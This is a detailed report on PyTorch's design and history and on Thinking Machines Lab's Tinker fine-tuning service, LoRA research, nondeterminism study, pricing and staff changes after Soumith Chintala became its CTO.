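The simplest optimiser subtracts a small multiple of each gradient from its weight. With a multiple of 0.01, w falls to 2.72 and b to 0.86. The error is then 6.3², or 39.69, almost a fifth lower than before the step.

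The backward walk finds every gradient in one pass, which makes it the only practical approach for a model with 200 billion weights. An engineer could also find the gradients by changing one weight at a time, as in the check above, but would have to run the model again for each weight.

The method depends on the recorded values still being correct. If a program overwrote s = 7 with another number before the backward pass, the gradients would be wrong, and the error might go unnoticed. PyTorch therefore keeps a version count for each array and stops with an error if the count has changed unexpectedly. Paszke and his co-authors chose this over having PyTorch copy the values automatically, because hidden copies would have slowed some programs for reasons that users would struggle to find.

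### Running the code or declaring a graph

PyTorch makes a new record each time the program runs. TensorFlow, Google's rival framework, released in 2015, originally required researchers to define the whole calculation as a fixed graph before feeding numbers through it. In early TensorFlow, the line that multiplied w by x only added a multiplication step to the graph, and the researcher saw the result, 6, after running the graph. *Symbolic Techniques for Deep Learning* (2020) explains that PyTorch's variables hold actual values, while TensorFlow's held references to steps in the graph.

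PyTorch's method makes mistakes much easier to find. A researcher who suspects that the addition is wrong can print s and see 7. The method also makes irregular data easy to handle. If the insurer's model reads claims one page at a time, an ordinary Python loop can process a two-page claim as well as a fifty-page one. A fixed graph needs a special looping operation, which is harder to write and inspect.

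The fixed graph also has advantages. Because the software can examine the whole calculation in advance, it can combine steps, plan its use of memory, and run the result on a phone or server without Python. PyTorch originally handled one operation at a time and could do none of this automatically.

Researchers mostly preferred to run their code directly. In *PyTorch 2*, Ansel, Yang and colleagues (2024) called the preference overwhelming. They work on PyTorch and might be expected to think so, but they also gave better evidence than their opinion when they pointed out that frameworks built around fixed graphs, including TensorFlow, later adopted direct execution.

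### Who designed it

Ronan Collobert, Clement Farabet and Koray Kavukcuoglu had already used this approach in Torch7, a framework they wrote in about 2010. Torch7 ran operations immediately, but its users had to program in Lua, a much less popular language than Python. Chintala became one of Torch7's official maintainers in 2014.

In early 2016, Adam Paszke, a student at the University of Warsaw, wrote to Chintala looking for an internship. Facebook's Torch team then had about three people. Chintala asked Paszke to build the next version of Torch, and Sam Gross, who was between projects, joined full time, according to *PyTorch's design origins* (2023), a history on Chintala's website, soumith.ch. Zeming Lin joined because he loved Chainer, a Japanese framework, and kept telling the others how good it was.

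PyTorch took the idea of recording a calculation as it runs from Chainer. Much of its approach to gradients came from torch-autograd, an add-on for Torch that drew on a Python library called Autograd. The PyTorch team gave its own gradient software the same name, thinking it was a generic term, and later apologised to Autograd's developers.

PyTorch borrowed from Chainer, but its team also added the version counts and a simpler way of assembling a network from layers, both of which Chainer's developers later adopted. Chintala credited PyTorch's main sources before the project was famous. He had named them by March 2017, two months after PyTorch's release, in the forum thread *PyTorch Tutorial for Deep Learning Researchers*.

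The 2019 paper lists Paszke first among its 21 authors and Chintala last, a position often given to the project's senior person. This fits the other accounts, in which Paszke was the leading designer of the early software, while Chintala recruited the team, took part in the design and decided what the project was for.

### Design principles and speed

The 2019 paper sets out four principles:

- PyTorch should feel like ordinary Python.
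- Researchers come first, so the software should hide complexity from them.
- Speed matters, but not at any price. Losing 10% of it for a much simpler tool is acceptable, and losing 100% is not.
- A simple, slightly incomplete design is better than a complete one that is hard to maintain, because the time saved can go into keeping up with the field.

The researchers measured how much speed they had given up by training six models on one workstation with a single Nvidia chip, using PyTorch and up to five other frameworks. The first four models in the table recognise images, and their speeds are in images per second. GNMTv2 translates text (tokens per second) and NCF recommends products (samples per second).

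| Model | PyTorch | TensorFlow | Fastest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1,547 | 1,422 | MXNet, 1,554 |
| VGG-19 | 119 | 66 | MXNet, 113 |
| ResNet-50 | 212 | 200 | Chainer, 219 |
| MobileNet | 463 | 216 | PaddlePaddle, 557 |
| GNMTv2 | 15,512 | 9,631 | TensorFlow, 9,631 |
| NCF | 5.4 million | 4.8 million | TensorFlow, 4.8 million |

PyTorch had the highest average speed on three models. Its worst result was on MobileNet, where it was 17% slower than PaddlePaddle, a framework from the Chinese company Baidu. TensorFlow was the only rival with results for the last two models.

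Paszke and colleagues said the frameworks ran at similar speeds because they used the same Nvidia libraries for most of the arithmetic. The test therefore shows mainly that running Python line by line added little delay. PyTorch's developers ran the test themselves, and they used a single chip, so it doesn't show how the frameworks compared on large clusters. It does support their main claim, which many engineers had doubted, that a framework could be convenient without being slow.

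### How torch.compile recovers speed

As chips got faster, handling one operation at a time became more costly. Suppose w, x and b in the earlier formula are arrays of a million numbers each. The multiplication kernel reads two arrays from memory and writes one, the addition kernel does the same, and the squaring kernel reads one and writes one. Together they move eight million numbers. A single "fused" kernel could read w, x and b, do all the arithmetic and write y, moving only four million. Moving data often takes longer than the arithmetic, so this could nearly halve the running time. (Training saves less, because the backward pass needs some of the intermediate values.)

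To fuse operations, the software must have the upcoming ones in advance, so it has to recover a graph of them from ordinary Python. The team tried several methods that worked badly. One recorded the operations in a sample run and replayed them. If a program adds 1 to some arrays and subtracts 1 from others, a recording of a run that subtracted will subtract 1 from every array, without any warning.

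Another, TorchScript, translated the researcher's code into a restricted form of Python, and a single unsupported feature made the translation fail. It handled only 36 of 80 models in a varied test collection. In *Decisions and Pivots on PyTorch* (soumith.ch, 2022), Chintala called it "a rough ride" because Python is a large language and people like to use most of it.

The method that worked, torch.compile, arrived with PyTorch 2 in March 2023. A researcher uses it by adding one line to an existing program. Just before a Python function runs, a component called TorchDynamo examines the function's low-level instructions and collects the PyTorch operations into a graph. A second component, TorchInductor, turns the graph into fused kernels.

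TorchDynamo also stores the conditions under which the compiled code is valid, such as the size and type of each array. If these conditions still hold the next time the function runs, PyTorch uses the compiled version. Otherwise it compiles a new one.

When TorchDynamo reaches code it cannot handle, such as a call to an outside library, it compiles the operations before that point, lets Python run that code as usual, and then resumes compiling. Such code therefore makes the program slower but does not stop it from running, which is the main improvement on TorchScript.

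Ansel and colleagues tested more than 180 models on an Nvidia A100, then a common data-centre chip. On average, compiled models ran 2.27 times as fast when producing output and 1.41 times as fast in training. TorchDynamo handled 74 of the 80 models in the varied collection, twice as many as TorchScript. It also handled every model in two other collections.

The compiler first breaks large operations into small ones, so it loses time unless it can combine them again. When the researchers switched off both methods of combining operations, compiled training ran at 0.59 times the speed of ordinary PyTorch on one collection.

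The timings exclude warm-up runs and the optimiser's work, so a short job would gain less. *TorchBench* (2023) found that an early version used more of the chip's memory and took a long time to compile. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) examines faults that can make a compiled model produce wrong results without an error message, a serious risk when a training run costs millions.

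Chintala probably deserves less credit for torch.compile than for PyTorch's original direction. Jason Ansel is the torch.compile paper's first author, and TorchDynamo was already a prototype when Chintala returned from robotics in 2022. By Chintala's count, PyTorch went through five compiler designs before arriving at one that seemed right, so his record on compilers includes several years of serious mistakes.

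### From Facebook to a foundation

PyTorch began with very little money. Paszke and three fellow students wrote the first version of its software for training across several machines as a class project. Critics called the framework a toy, not ready for commercial products. In 2018 Chintala agreed to merge PyTorch with Caffe2, another Facebook framework, which brought a larger team and steadier funding.

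After the merger, only Facebook engineers could add code to the project, and Chintala knew this would frustrate outside contributors for several years. For about two years, the compiler team worked on running models in products instead of making research faster, and rival compilers overtook PyTorch's. Researchers joked that nothing had changed since version 0.4. But the merger also let people use PyTorch in self-driving cars, mobile apps and recommendation systems. Chintala publicly took responsibility for the decision to merge.

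Outside contributors remained important to PyTorch. *Welcoming PyTorch to the Linux Foundation* (Zemlin, 2022) reports that more than 2,400 people contributed in the year to August 2022. That total includes people who reported faults or wrote documentation as well as code. Hardware makers had reason to help, since a chip that ran PyTorch badly would be hard to sell. Nvidia and Intel employees are among the co-authors of the project's papers, and Google worked with the team to support its own AI chips.

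In September 2022, Meta handed PyTorch to the new PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Chintala announced the move in a post by PyTorch (2022). AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia took seats on the governing board, which makes business decisions. The people who maintain the code make the technical ones. Competitors could now invest in PyTorch without Meta owning it. The chipmaker Nvidia said in a statement published by the Linux Foundation that it wanted PyTorch to perform excellently on its own platform.

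The move did not end the project's dependence on Meta. Most of the people who wrote the PyTorch 2 paper, published in 2024, worked there. Testing changes to the software costs more than $1.5 million a month, and Meta and Amazon Web Services pay the largest shares, according to a review of 2025 by PyTorch (2026). The foundation is trying to get more companies to share the cost.

### PyTorch in 2026

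The PyTorch Foundation now hosts much more than the original framework. In 2025 it took on vLLM, which runs trained models efficiently, and DeepSpeed and Ray, which help spread work across many machines. By the time of the December progress report *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026), it also hosted Helion, a language for writing kernels, and Safetensors, a file format for weights. PyTorch had four major releases in 2025. One of the foundation's working groups helps chipmakers add support for new hardware without changing the core code.

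The annual conference, which Chintala remembered as a gathering of 300 people, drew more than 3,500 to San Jose in October 2026, according to PyTorch (2026). The Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon took part in a separate event in Shanghai, according to PyTorch's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai*. Nvidia's competitors need PyTorch at least as much as Nvidia does, because few customers will rewrite their programs to try a new chip.

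When he left Meta, Chintala said PyTorch had "90%+ adoption in AI", but he gave no source or definition for the figure. Counting research papers could give a very different result from counting chips in use, particularly since Google has its own framework, JAX, and trains some of the largest models.

Paszke and his co-authors tried to measure each framework's use by counting how often research papers mentioned it. They found 296 mentions of PyTorch among submissions to one conference in 2019, but papers may mention software their authors did not use.

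Later research supports the general claim but gives no percentage. *Flashlight* (2025) describes PyTorch as widely adopted and attributes this to direct execution. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (2026) calls PyTorch 2 a leading framework in universities and industry. PyTorch is among the most widely used frameworks and probably the most widely used in research, but the 90% figure is best treated as a founder's estimate.

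### Chintala's working habits

Chintala put ease of use ahead of speed, including when this made PyTorch look worse. When people asked how fast it was, he would say that it was more flexible and probably within 10% of the alternatives, even when he knew it was faster. In *Growing open-source from Torch to PyTorch* (soumith.ch, 2021), he explained that the Torch team had wasted a lot of effort on improving its results in other people's comparisons. PyTorch's developers therefore ignored speed rankings and did not enter the industry's standard benchmark, although the 2019 paper included their own tests. A company that sells models will find this harder to do, because customers choose models partly by their scores.

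He also started by serving only machine-learning researchers, because TensorFlow reportedly had 10 to 30 times as many developers and was trying to serve everyone. His team expanded to other users once the researchers were satisfied. He was betting that researchers would keep inventing unusual models that needed a flexible tool. If the field had settled on one standard design for a decade, a faster and more specialised framework might have won.

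Chintala relied on reading almost everything users wrote rather than on benchmarks. Within two years this meant about 500 notifications from the code-sharing site GitHub and more than 50 forum posts a day, and he was working 15-hour days. His colleague Edward Yang took over and made the work manageable by designing a process for handling the most important requests and accepting that others would go unanswered. Chintala was evidently very good at understanding users, but he admitted that his own first idea had been to hand the same impossible job to somebody else.

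As PyTorch gained users, their needs began to conflict. Researchers wanted flexibility, companies wanted stable products, and chipmakers wanted support for their hardware. Chintala's rule was to be stubborn about principles and flexible about everything else. He accepted Python over the objections of important Torch contributors, and later absorbed the Caffe2 team and welcomed Chainer's developers. He also made sure that new versions would still run old programs, so companies could build on PyTorch without rewriting their code every year.

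Chintala wanted other people to build on the framework too. For a long time, the project offered no prizes or bounties, because he thought payment would permanently change the community's culture. His team left gaps for outsiders to fill and filled them itself only when nobody else did. Meta could be this patient because it used PyTorch throughout its business and did not need to sell it. Thinking Machines Lab had to earn money from its tools, so Chintala would have to decide which to share and which to charge for.

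## What had the company already built before Chintala became chief technology officer?

Thinking Machines Lab launched its first product, Tinker, on 1 October 2025, while Chintala was still at Meta. The company published example code for free and planned to charge for the use of its machines. It also published its first four research posts before 6 November, when Chintala announced that he was leaving Meta. He could have influenced this work only indirectly, through PyTorch and the people who had worked on it.

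### Promises of openness

In February 2025, Thinking Machines Lab pledged to publish posts, papers and code, which Silicon Republic's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches AI start-up* (2025) described as a commitment to "open science". The company also made a narrower promise about safety on its website, saying it would help outside researchers by sharing code, datasets and model specs, which are written descriptions of how a model should behave.

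Murati was more specific in July, when she wrote on X that the first product would arrive within a couple of months, include "a significant open source component" and be useful to researchers and start-ups developing custom models. VentureBeat's *Mira Murati says her startup Thinking Machines will release new product* reproduced the post and noted that OpenAI had just postponed an open-weight model. Murati did not say which part would be open, and some readers may well have expected a model.

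The open part was the Tinker Cookbook, a library of code for common post-training methods. Anyone can read and change the code, but the company wrote it to run on Tinker, so it is most useful to paying customers.

Thinking Machines Lab soon acted on its promise to publish research. Its research blog, *Connectionism*, lists four posts in the seven weeks to 27 October 2025. Horace He led the first, on why models give inconsistent answers, and Schulman led one on fine-tuning. The other two were Jeremy Bernstein's *Modular Manifolds* and Kevin Lu's *On-Policy Distillation*. The pledge to publish was still on the company's website, in the same words, in July 2026. Research posts after Chintala's promotion therefore continued an existing policy.

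### How Tinker divides the work

Tinker is a service for fine-tuning open-weight models over the internet. The customer decides what the model learns and how, and the company runs the chips.

Suppose the insurer wants a model to learn from its ten thousand old claims. Its engineer writes a short Python program on an ordinary computer with no graphics chip. The program sends the claims to Tinker in groups and relies on a few basic calls:

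- `forward_backward` runs the model on a group of examples, measures its error and calculates the gradients.
- `optim_step` uses the gradients to adjust the weights.
- `sample` generates text from the model as it stands.
- `save_state` stores the model's progress.

In the one-line model from the account of PyTorch, the first call would calculate the two gradients, 28 and 14, and the second would use them to lower w and b. If the insurer sends 100 claims at a time, the program needs 100 pairs of these calls to go through all 10,000 claims once.

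Reinforcement learning uses the same calls in a different order. The program first requests several decisions on each claim, then scores them by a rule the insurer wrote and sends them back with their scores for training. Because the scoring rule and the training loop run on the insurer's own computer, its engineers can invent a new method without asking the company to support it.

According to *Tinker*, the service's documentation, Thinking Machines Lab handles everything else. Its software spreads the model across many chips, schedules the work and recovers when hardware fails. To move from a small model to one a hundred times larger, the customer changes only the model's name in the program.

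This arrangement was very close to PyTorch's design principles, since it hid complexity from researchers but let them keep control through ordinary Python. It also matched Horace He's July 2025 description of the company's research infrastructure as a way of "jointly optimizing researcher and GPU efficiency". A later product in the same style would therefore be poor evidence of Chintala's influence.

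Customers could not inspect or change the software that ran the cluster, but they could download the weights they had trained and use them with another provider. Baseten, which sells its own training service, uses Tinker's names for its calls, and Twinkle's *Tinker Client* lets programs written in Tinker's style run on an outside toolkit. An insurer unhappy with Tinker could presumably take much of its program elsewhere.

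### How LoRA makes the service affordable

Tinker uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. LoRA leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small added set.

Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning, usually called full fine-tuning, may change every number in a grid. LoRA adds a correction to the grid instead, and builds that correction from far fewer numbers. A column of three numbers multiplied by a row of three fills a grid of nine. With the column (1, 2, 3) and the row (2, 0, 1), the result is:

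| | 2 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **2** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **3** | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Six numbers determine all nine, but every row of the grid is then a multiple of the same row, so the correction can only take a simple form. Adding several such grids allows more complicated corrections, and the number of grids added is called the rank.

The saving is small for a grid of nine but very large at the size of a real model. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, LoRA needs 32 columns and 32 rows of 4,096 numbers each:

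2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144

The program therefore trains about 1.6% as many values as full fine-tuning would. In the usual notation, the new matrix is W + (α/r)BA, where W holds the original weights, B holds the columns and A holds the rows. The rank is r, and the constant α sets the strength of the correction. B starts at zero, so the model behaves as it did before until training changes B.

LoRA also needs much less memory. Full fine-tuning has to store a gradient and some running averages for every weight, often at higher precision than the weight itself, and usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model. LoRA stores these extra values only for the small set of weights it adds.

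LoRA suits Tinker mainly because it lets customers share a model. If the insurer and a chemistry laboratory both fine-tune the same model, Thinking Machines Lab can keep one copy of the original weights and a small set of added values for each customer. The company said at the launch that it used LoRA to run several customers' training on the same pool of chips, which lowered costs.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

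*LoRA Without Regret*, which Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab published two days before Tinker's launch, tested whether LoRA could produce models as good as those from full fine-tuning. They used both methods on models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. For each setting they tried a range of learning rates, which control how far the weights move at each step. LoRA worked best at a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning did, a difference they could not explain, so comparing the methods at a single rate would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

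On small and medium-sized sets of examples, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning, and just as quickly. It fell behind in three situations:

- The examples contained more information than the added values could hold. LoRA did not stop learning at that point, but it learned more slowly.
- The program used very large groups of examples for each adjustment. Raising the rank did not help, although both methods did best with smaller groups anyway.
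- The researchers applied LoRA only to a model's attention layers, which relate each token (a word or fragment of a word) to the others, as the original LoRA paper had recommended. It did much better on the layers that hold most of the weights, even with about the same number of trained values.

A rough calculation suggests that LoRA has enough capacity for the insurer's claims. If each of the ten thousand claims is 1,000 tokens long, the set has ten million tokens. Schulman's team estimated that typical text contains about one bit of information per token, so the claims would contain about ten million bits. Earlier research that they cite found that a network can store about two bits per weight. At rank 32, LoRA adds roughly 90 million weights to a model of eight billion, enough to store about 180 million bits. Pretraining on trillions of tokens would exceed that capacity many times over.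 Tinker's method was therefore unsuitable for building a new model from scratch, and the company would need other training software for Inkling.

The most striking result was that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at rank 1. Schulman's team had expected this because an attempt at a maths problem may run to thousands of tokens, but its score carries only about one bit of information, such as right or wrong. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the model had at most 320,000 bits to learn, and rank 1 gave it three million trained values. The team predicted that LoRA could also reproduce the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which had used 5.3 million attempts.

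LoRA also requires less arithmetic than full fine-tuning. For a matrix with N rows and columns, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications per token: N² to run the model, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers and N² to calculate the gradients of the weights. LoRA skips the last of these and adds 6Nr for its own small matrices of rank r. For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 32, LoRA takes 34.3 million multiplications per token instead of 50.3 million, or 68% as many.

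The company stood to benefit from these findings, since it was about to sell a service that offered only LoRA. But the experiments are detailed enough for others to check, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives instructions for reproducing them with Hugging Face's free training software. Model size is a better reason for caution. The study's mixture-of-experts model, a type that uses only some of its weights for each token, had 30 billion weights, and by December 2025 Tinker offered one with a trillion. Schulman's team listed the best way to apply LoRA to mixture-of-experts models as an open question.

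### Why the same prompt can produce different answers

Horace He's study for Thinking Machines Lab, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, was closer to Chintala's field. Horace He had worked on compilers in Meta's PyTorch team before joining the company, according to the introduction to his talk *Building Machine Learning Systems for a Trillion Trillion Floating Point Operations*. The company therefore had this PyTorch expertise at least two months before it hired Chintala, the project's co-creator.

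At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A user who wants consistent answers can set the "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero. The software then always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer. In practice the answers often differ, even when the model runs on the user's own machines. The insurer could therefore approve a claim in the morning and refuse an identical one in the afternoon.

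The problem starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds the total of 1,008 up to 1,010.

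Horace He showed that the parallel design of graphics chips was not the main cause of inconsistent results, although many engineers had blamed it. These chips run thousands of calculations at once, and the calculations may finish in an unpredictable order. But when the same chip multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, the results are identical down to the last digit. Running a language model normally involves no operation whose result depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

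The cause is the number of other people using the service. A server processes several users' prompts together, in a batch, because a chip is inefficient when it handles one at a time. In a large batch, the kernel can assign each sum to a single core, one of the chip's many processing units. In a small batch that would leave cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds their partial results. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding.

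The differences are usually tiny. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

Horace He and his colleagues wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Attention was the hardest operation to make batch-invariant. An ordinary kernel may divide 1,000 entries into four parts of 250 to occupy four cores, and into a different number of parts when the server is busier. The new kernel always cuts the entries into pieces of 256, with 232 left over, so the divisions fall in the same places every time.

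To test the kernels, the team gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. With ordinary kernels, they got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

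Consistency made the model slower. On one chip, a smaller Qwen3 model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with ordinary software. The first version of the new kernels took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, still about 60% longer than the ordinary software. The team had not put much effort into speed, so a later version might do better. An insurer might accept the delay for decisions it must justify to a regulator, but a company running a busy chatbot probably would not.

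The study was also useful in the company's own research. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the model's attempts and another trains the model on them. If the two programs round numbers differently, the model is in effect learning from the attempts of a slightly different model. When the team trained a model on maths problems without correcting for this mismatch, its scores collapsed partway through. Training ran smoothly with a standard statistical correction, and also when the team made the two programs agree exactly. Exact agreement is a neater solution, but it had no clear advantage over the standard correction in this experiment.

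The software developer Simon Willison found the argument about batch size convincing. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, 2025) instead addressed the rounding errors, proposing to store a model's weights in 16 bits but do all the arithmetic in 32. This makes the errors much smaller, so they change fewer of the model's choices, but the order of the sums can still vary.

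Thinking Machines Lab was already building on PyTorch in September 2025, when it released most of its code for the study. The kernels replace standard PyTorch operations without requiring changes to the rest of a program, and the demonstration runs on vLLM, open-source software that the PyTorch Foundation now hosts.

### Tinker since its launch

The company opened Tinker, its AI fine-tuning service, to everyone on 12 December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). It also added image input and Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI. Users could also run a model in programs written for OpenAI's interface, even while the model was still training, according to Thinking Machines Lab's announcement, *Tinker*.

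Chintala had been at the company for about a month and may have worked on this release, though there is no report that he did. Thinking Machines Lab had already planned to add image input, which its documentation at the October launch listed as a future feature along with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning had still not appeared by the autumn of 2026, when the company's price list included only LoRA training.

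By then customers could choose from more than 20 models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* lists models from Nvidia, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and three from the company's own Inkling family. Customers pay per million tokens, with separate prices for reading text, generating it and training on it. The last column below shows the cost of training once on the insurer's ten million tokens.

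| Model | Developer | Total weights | Active weights | Training price per million tokens | Insurer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | $0.396 | $3.96 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 8 billion | 8 billion | $0.44 | $4.40 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | 594 billion | 17 billion | $1.50 | $15.00 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | 975 billion | 41 billion | $5.61 | $56.10 |
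| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $32.00 | $320.00 |

The price depends more on a model's active weights, the ones it uses for each token, than on its total weights, because the active weights determine how much arithmetic the chips do. Kimi K3.1 Pro is available only in a version for very long texts, which adds to its price. Reinforcement learning costs more than these figures because the customer also pays for every attempt the model generates.

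The company charges much less for its own newest model than this rule implies. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B also has 17 billion active weights, but training it costs $6.60 per million tokens, more than four times the price of Inkling 2 Small. The company may run its own model more efficiently, or it may be accepting a lower margin to attract users.

In *Tinker Model Pricing*, Huynh (2026) judged Tinker cheap for occasional experiments and for large mixture-of-experts models. For small models that customers could run themselves, he estimated that Tinker cost two to four times as much as renting chips. He wrote for Beam, a cloud company that competes with Tinker, but the comparison is plausible. Customers who rent chips pay for idle time and have to do the engineering work that Tinker's price includes.

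Models don't stay on the service for long. On 12 June 2026 the company retired 19 of them, including every Llama model it offered, so customers could no longer train or run them there. If the insurer had fine-tuned one of these, it would have needed to download the weights or start again with a newer model. The right to download weights is therefore more valuable than it might have seemed at launch.

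### Users and one result

The first known users were mostly academic. Before the launch, a team at Princeton trained models to prove mathematical theorems, and a chemistry group at Stanford trained one to reason about chemistry problems. Researchers at Berkeley tested their own reinforcement-learning method, in which several AI agents used tools over many steps. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a Qwen3 model on tasks in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted.

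The forecasting company Mantic, a customer since the launch, has given one of the fullest accounts of a commercial use. Two of its researchers, Scott Jeen and Matthew Aitchison, described their results in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post on Thinking Machines Lab's website dated 19 March 2026.

Mantic's system makes a forecast in two stages. AI agents first search for relevant information, and a language model then reads it and estimates a probability. Forecasters had generally used a standard model for the second stage. To test whether training a model specifically for forecasting would help, Jeen and Aitchison trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 questions on whether an event would happen before a given date. The more probability the model gave to the actual outcome, the higher its reward.

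They tested it on questions from a 2025 tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus. Perfect forecasts would score 100, and answering 50% to every question would score zero. Answering 18.8% every time, the share of the previous tournament's questions that had ended in "yes", would have scored 22.3. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Its lead over the 22.3 baseline grew by more than 40%.

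Mantic and Thinking Machines Lab both benefit from a good result, and the rival models date from 2025, so the narrow lead over them means little now. The improvement over the same model before training is stronger evidence that Tinker was useful. Jeen and Aitchison also looked for the combination of models that forecast best together. Their fine-tuned model and xAI's Grok 4 contributed most to it. The fine-tuned model helped because it was about as accurate as the leading models but tended to make different mistakes.

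## What has happened to the company's staff, money and computing power since?

Thinking Machines Lab grew from roughly 100 people to more than 150 in the four months after Chintala became CTO, although rivals kept hiring its early staff. It also arranged a very large supply of Nvidia chips for 2027. Raising money has taken longer, and a funding round first reported in September had apparently not closed by early December 2026.

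### Departures in spring 2026

By mid-May, 13 of the 42 founding team members had left, according to Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026). Seven had gone to Meta, five to OpenAI and one to Elon Musk's xAI. The 13 include Zoph, Metz and Tulloch.

Meta was still hiring from Thinking Machines Lab that spring. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) counted five hires on 21 April, and TechCrunch's *Meta's loss is Thinking Machines' gain* counted seven later that month. Some of the difference may be earlier moves that reporters had not yet noticed.

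Joshua Gross was probably the most serious loss for Tinker, which he had helped build and launch. By mid-April he had joined Meta to lead engineering teams, according to *Meta has now poached five founding members* (2026) in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. Tinker was still the company's only product, and it relied heavily on the kind of infrastructure work Chintala knew best.

Pay was a major reason for the departures. One former employee who had compared notes with colleagues told Business Insider that some offers reached hundreds of millions of dollars in cash and shares over several years. Sam Agre, a recruiter, said the company's ordinary engineers were so hard to tempt away that he put "$1.5 million" in the subject lines of his messages. The company advertised salaries of $350,000 to $475,000, less than a third of that amount, though the advertised salaries exclude shares.

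The shares also affected when people left. Start-ups usually give employees their shares gradually, starting at the end of the first year, a threshold known as the one-year cliff. Suppose an engineer joined in February 2025 and was due to receive 0.1% of the company over four years. An engineer who left after eleven months would have received no shares, while one who stayed for twelve would have owned a quarter of that stake, worth $3 million on paper at the $12 billion valuation, and received another $250,000 worth each month after that.

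The cliff encourages people to stay for a year. But Murati had hired many people at about the same time, so in early 2026 many of them became free to leave with some shares. In March the company advertised for someone to redesign how it awarded equity.

Business Insider's sources mainly blamed pay and the cliff for the departures, not the change of CTO. Chintala may have influenced who stayed, but these pressures would have existed under Zoph too.

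### New staff

The company hired faster than it lost people. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) put its staff at about 120 on 10 March, up from about 30 a year earlier. Later reports put it at roughly 130 in mid-April (Shopifreaks), about 140 later that month (TechCrunch) and more than 150 in mid-May (Business Insider).

If the company had about 100 employees in January and 150 in May, at least a third of the May staff had joined while Chintala was CTO. The 29 remaining members of the founding team made up about a fifth of the May staff. Chintala therefore had a chance to shape much of the technical staff, although it is not known which recruits he chose.

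Neal Wu, a founding member of the coding start-up Cognition, joined Thinking Machines early in the year. Liliang Ren came in March, when the company was about to release its first model. He had spent two and a half years at Microsoft pretraining OpenAI models for code. The company also hired Erik Wijmans from Apple and Jeffrey Tao, who had worked at Waymo, Windsurf and OpenAI.

Meta lost people to Thinking Machines Lab as well. TechCrunch listed Piotr Dollár as a recent recruit alongside Chintala. Dollár co-authored Segment Anything, Meta's model for outlining objects in images. Business Insider named Kenny Yu, who had been in a small group of prominent researchers in Meta's superintelligence effort. Both had joined Thinking Machines by May, but it is not clear that either followed Chintala there.

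Two of the company's most experienced PyTorch engineers joined before Chintala. Tulloch was a founder, and Horace He had arrived by July 2025. There is little sign that many PyTorch engineers followed Chintala, so his move looks more like part of an existing exchange of staff with Meta than the start of one.

Murati's company also recruited aggressively. When Business Insider asked Carina Hong, chief executive of the AI start-up Axiom Math, who had tried to hire most of her researchers, she immediately named Thinking Machines Lab.

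### Lilian Weng's return to OpenAI

On 28 July, thirteen days after the company released its first model, Inkling, Weng announced that she was stepping down. OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was rejoining it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*.

Weng said she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life, though she did not name a diagnosis. Stress and workload had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically". She had also felt guilty about taking sick leave while her colleagues were rushing to finish Inkling, according to Ramesh (2026), *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*.

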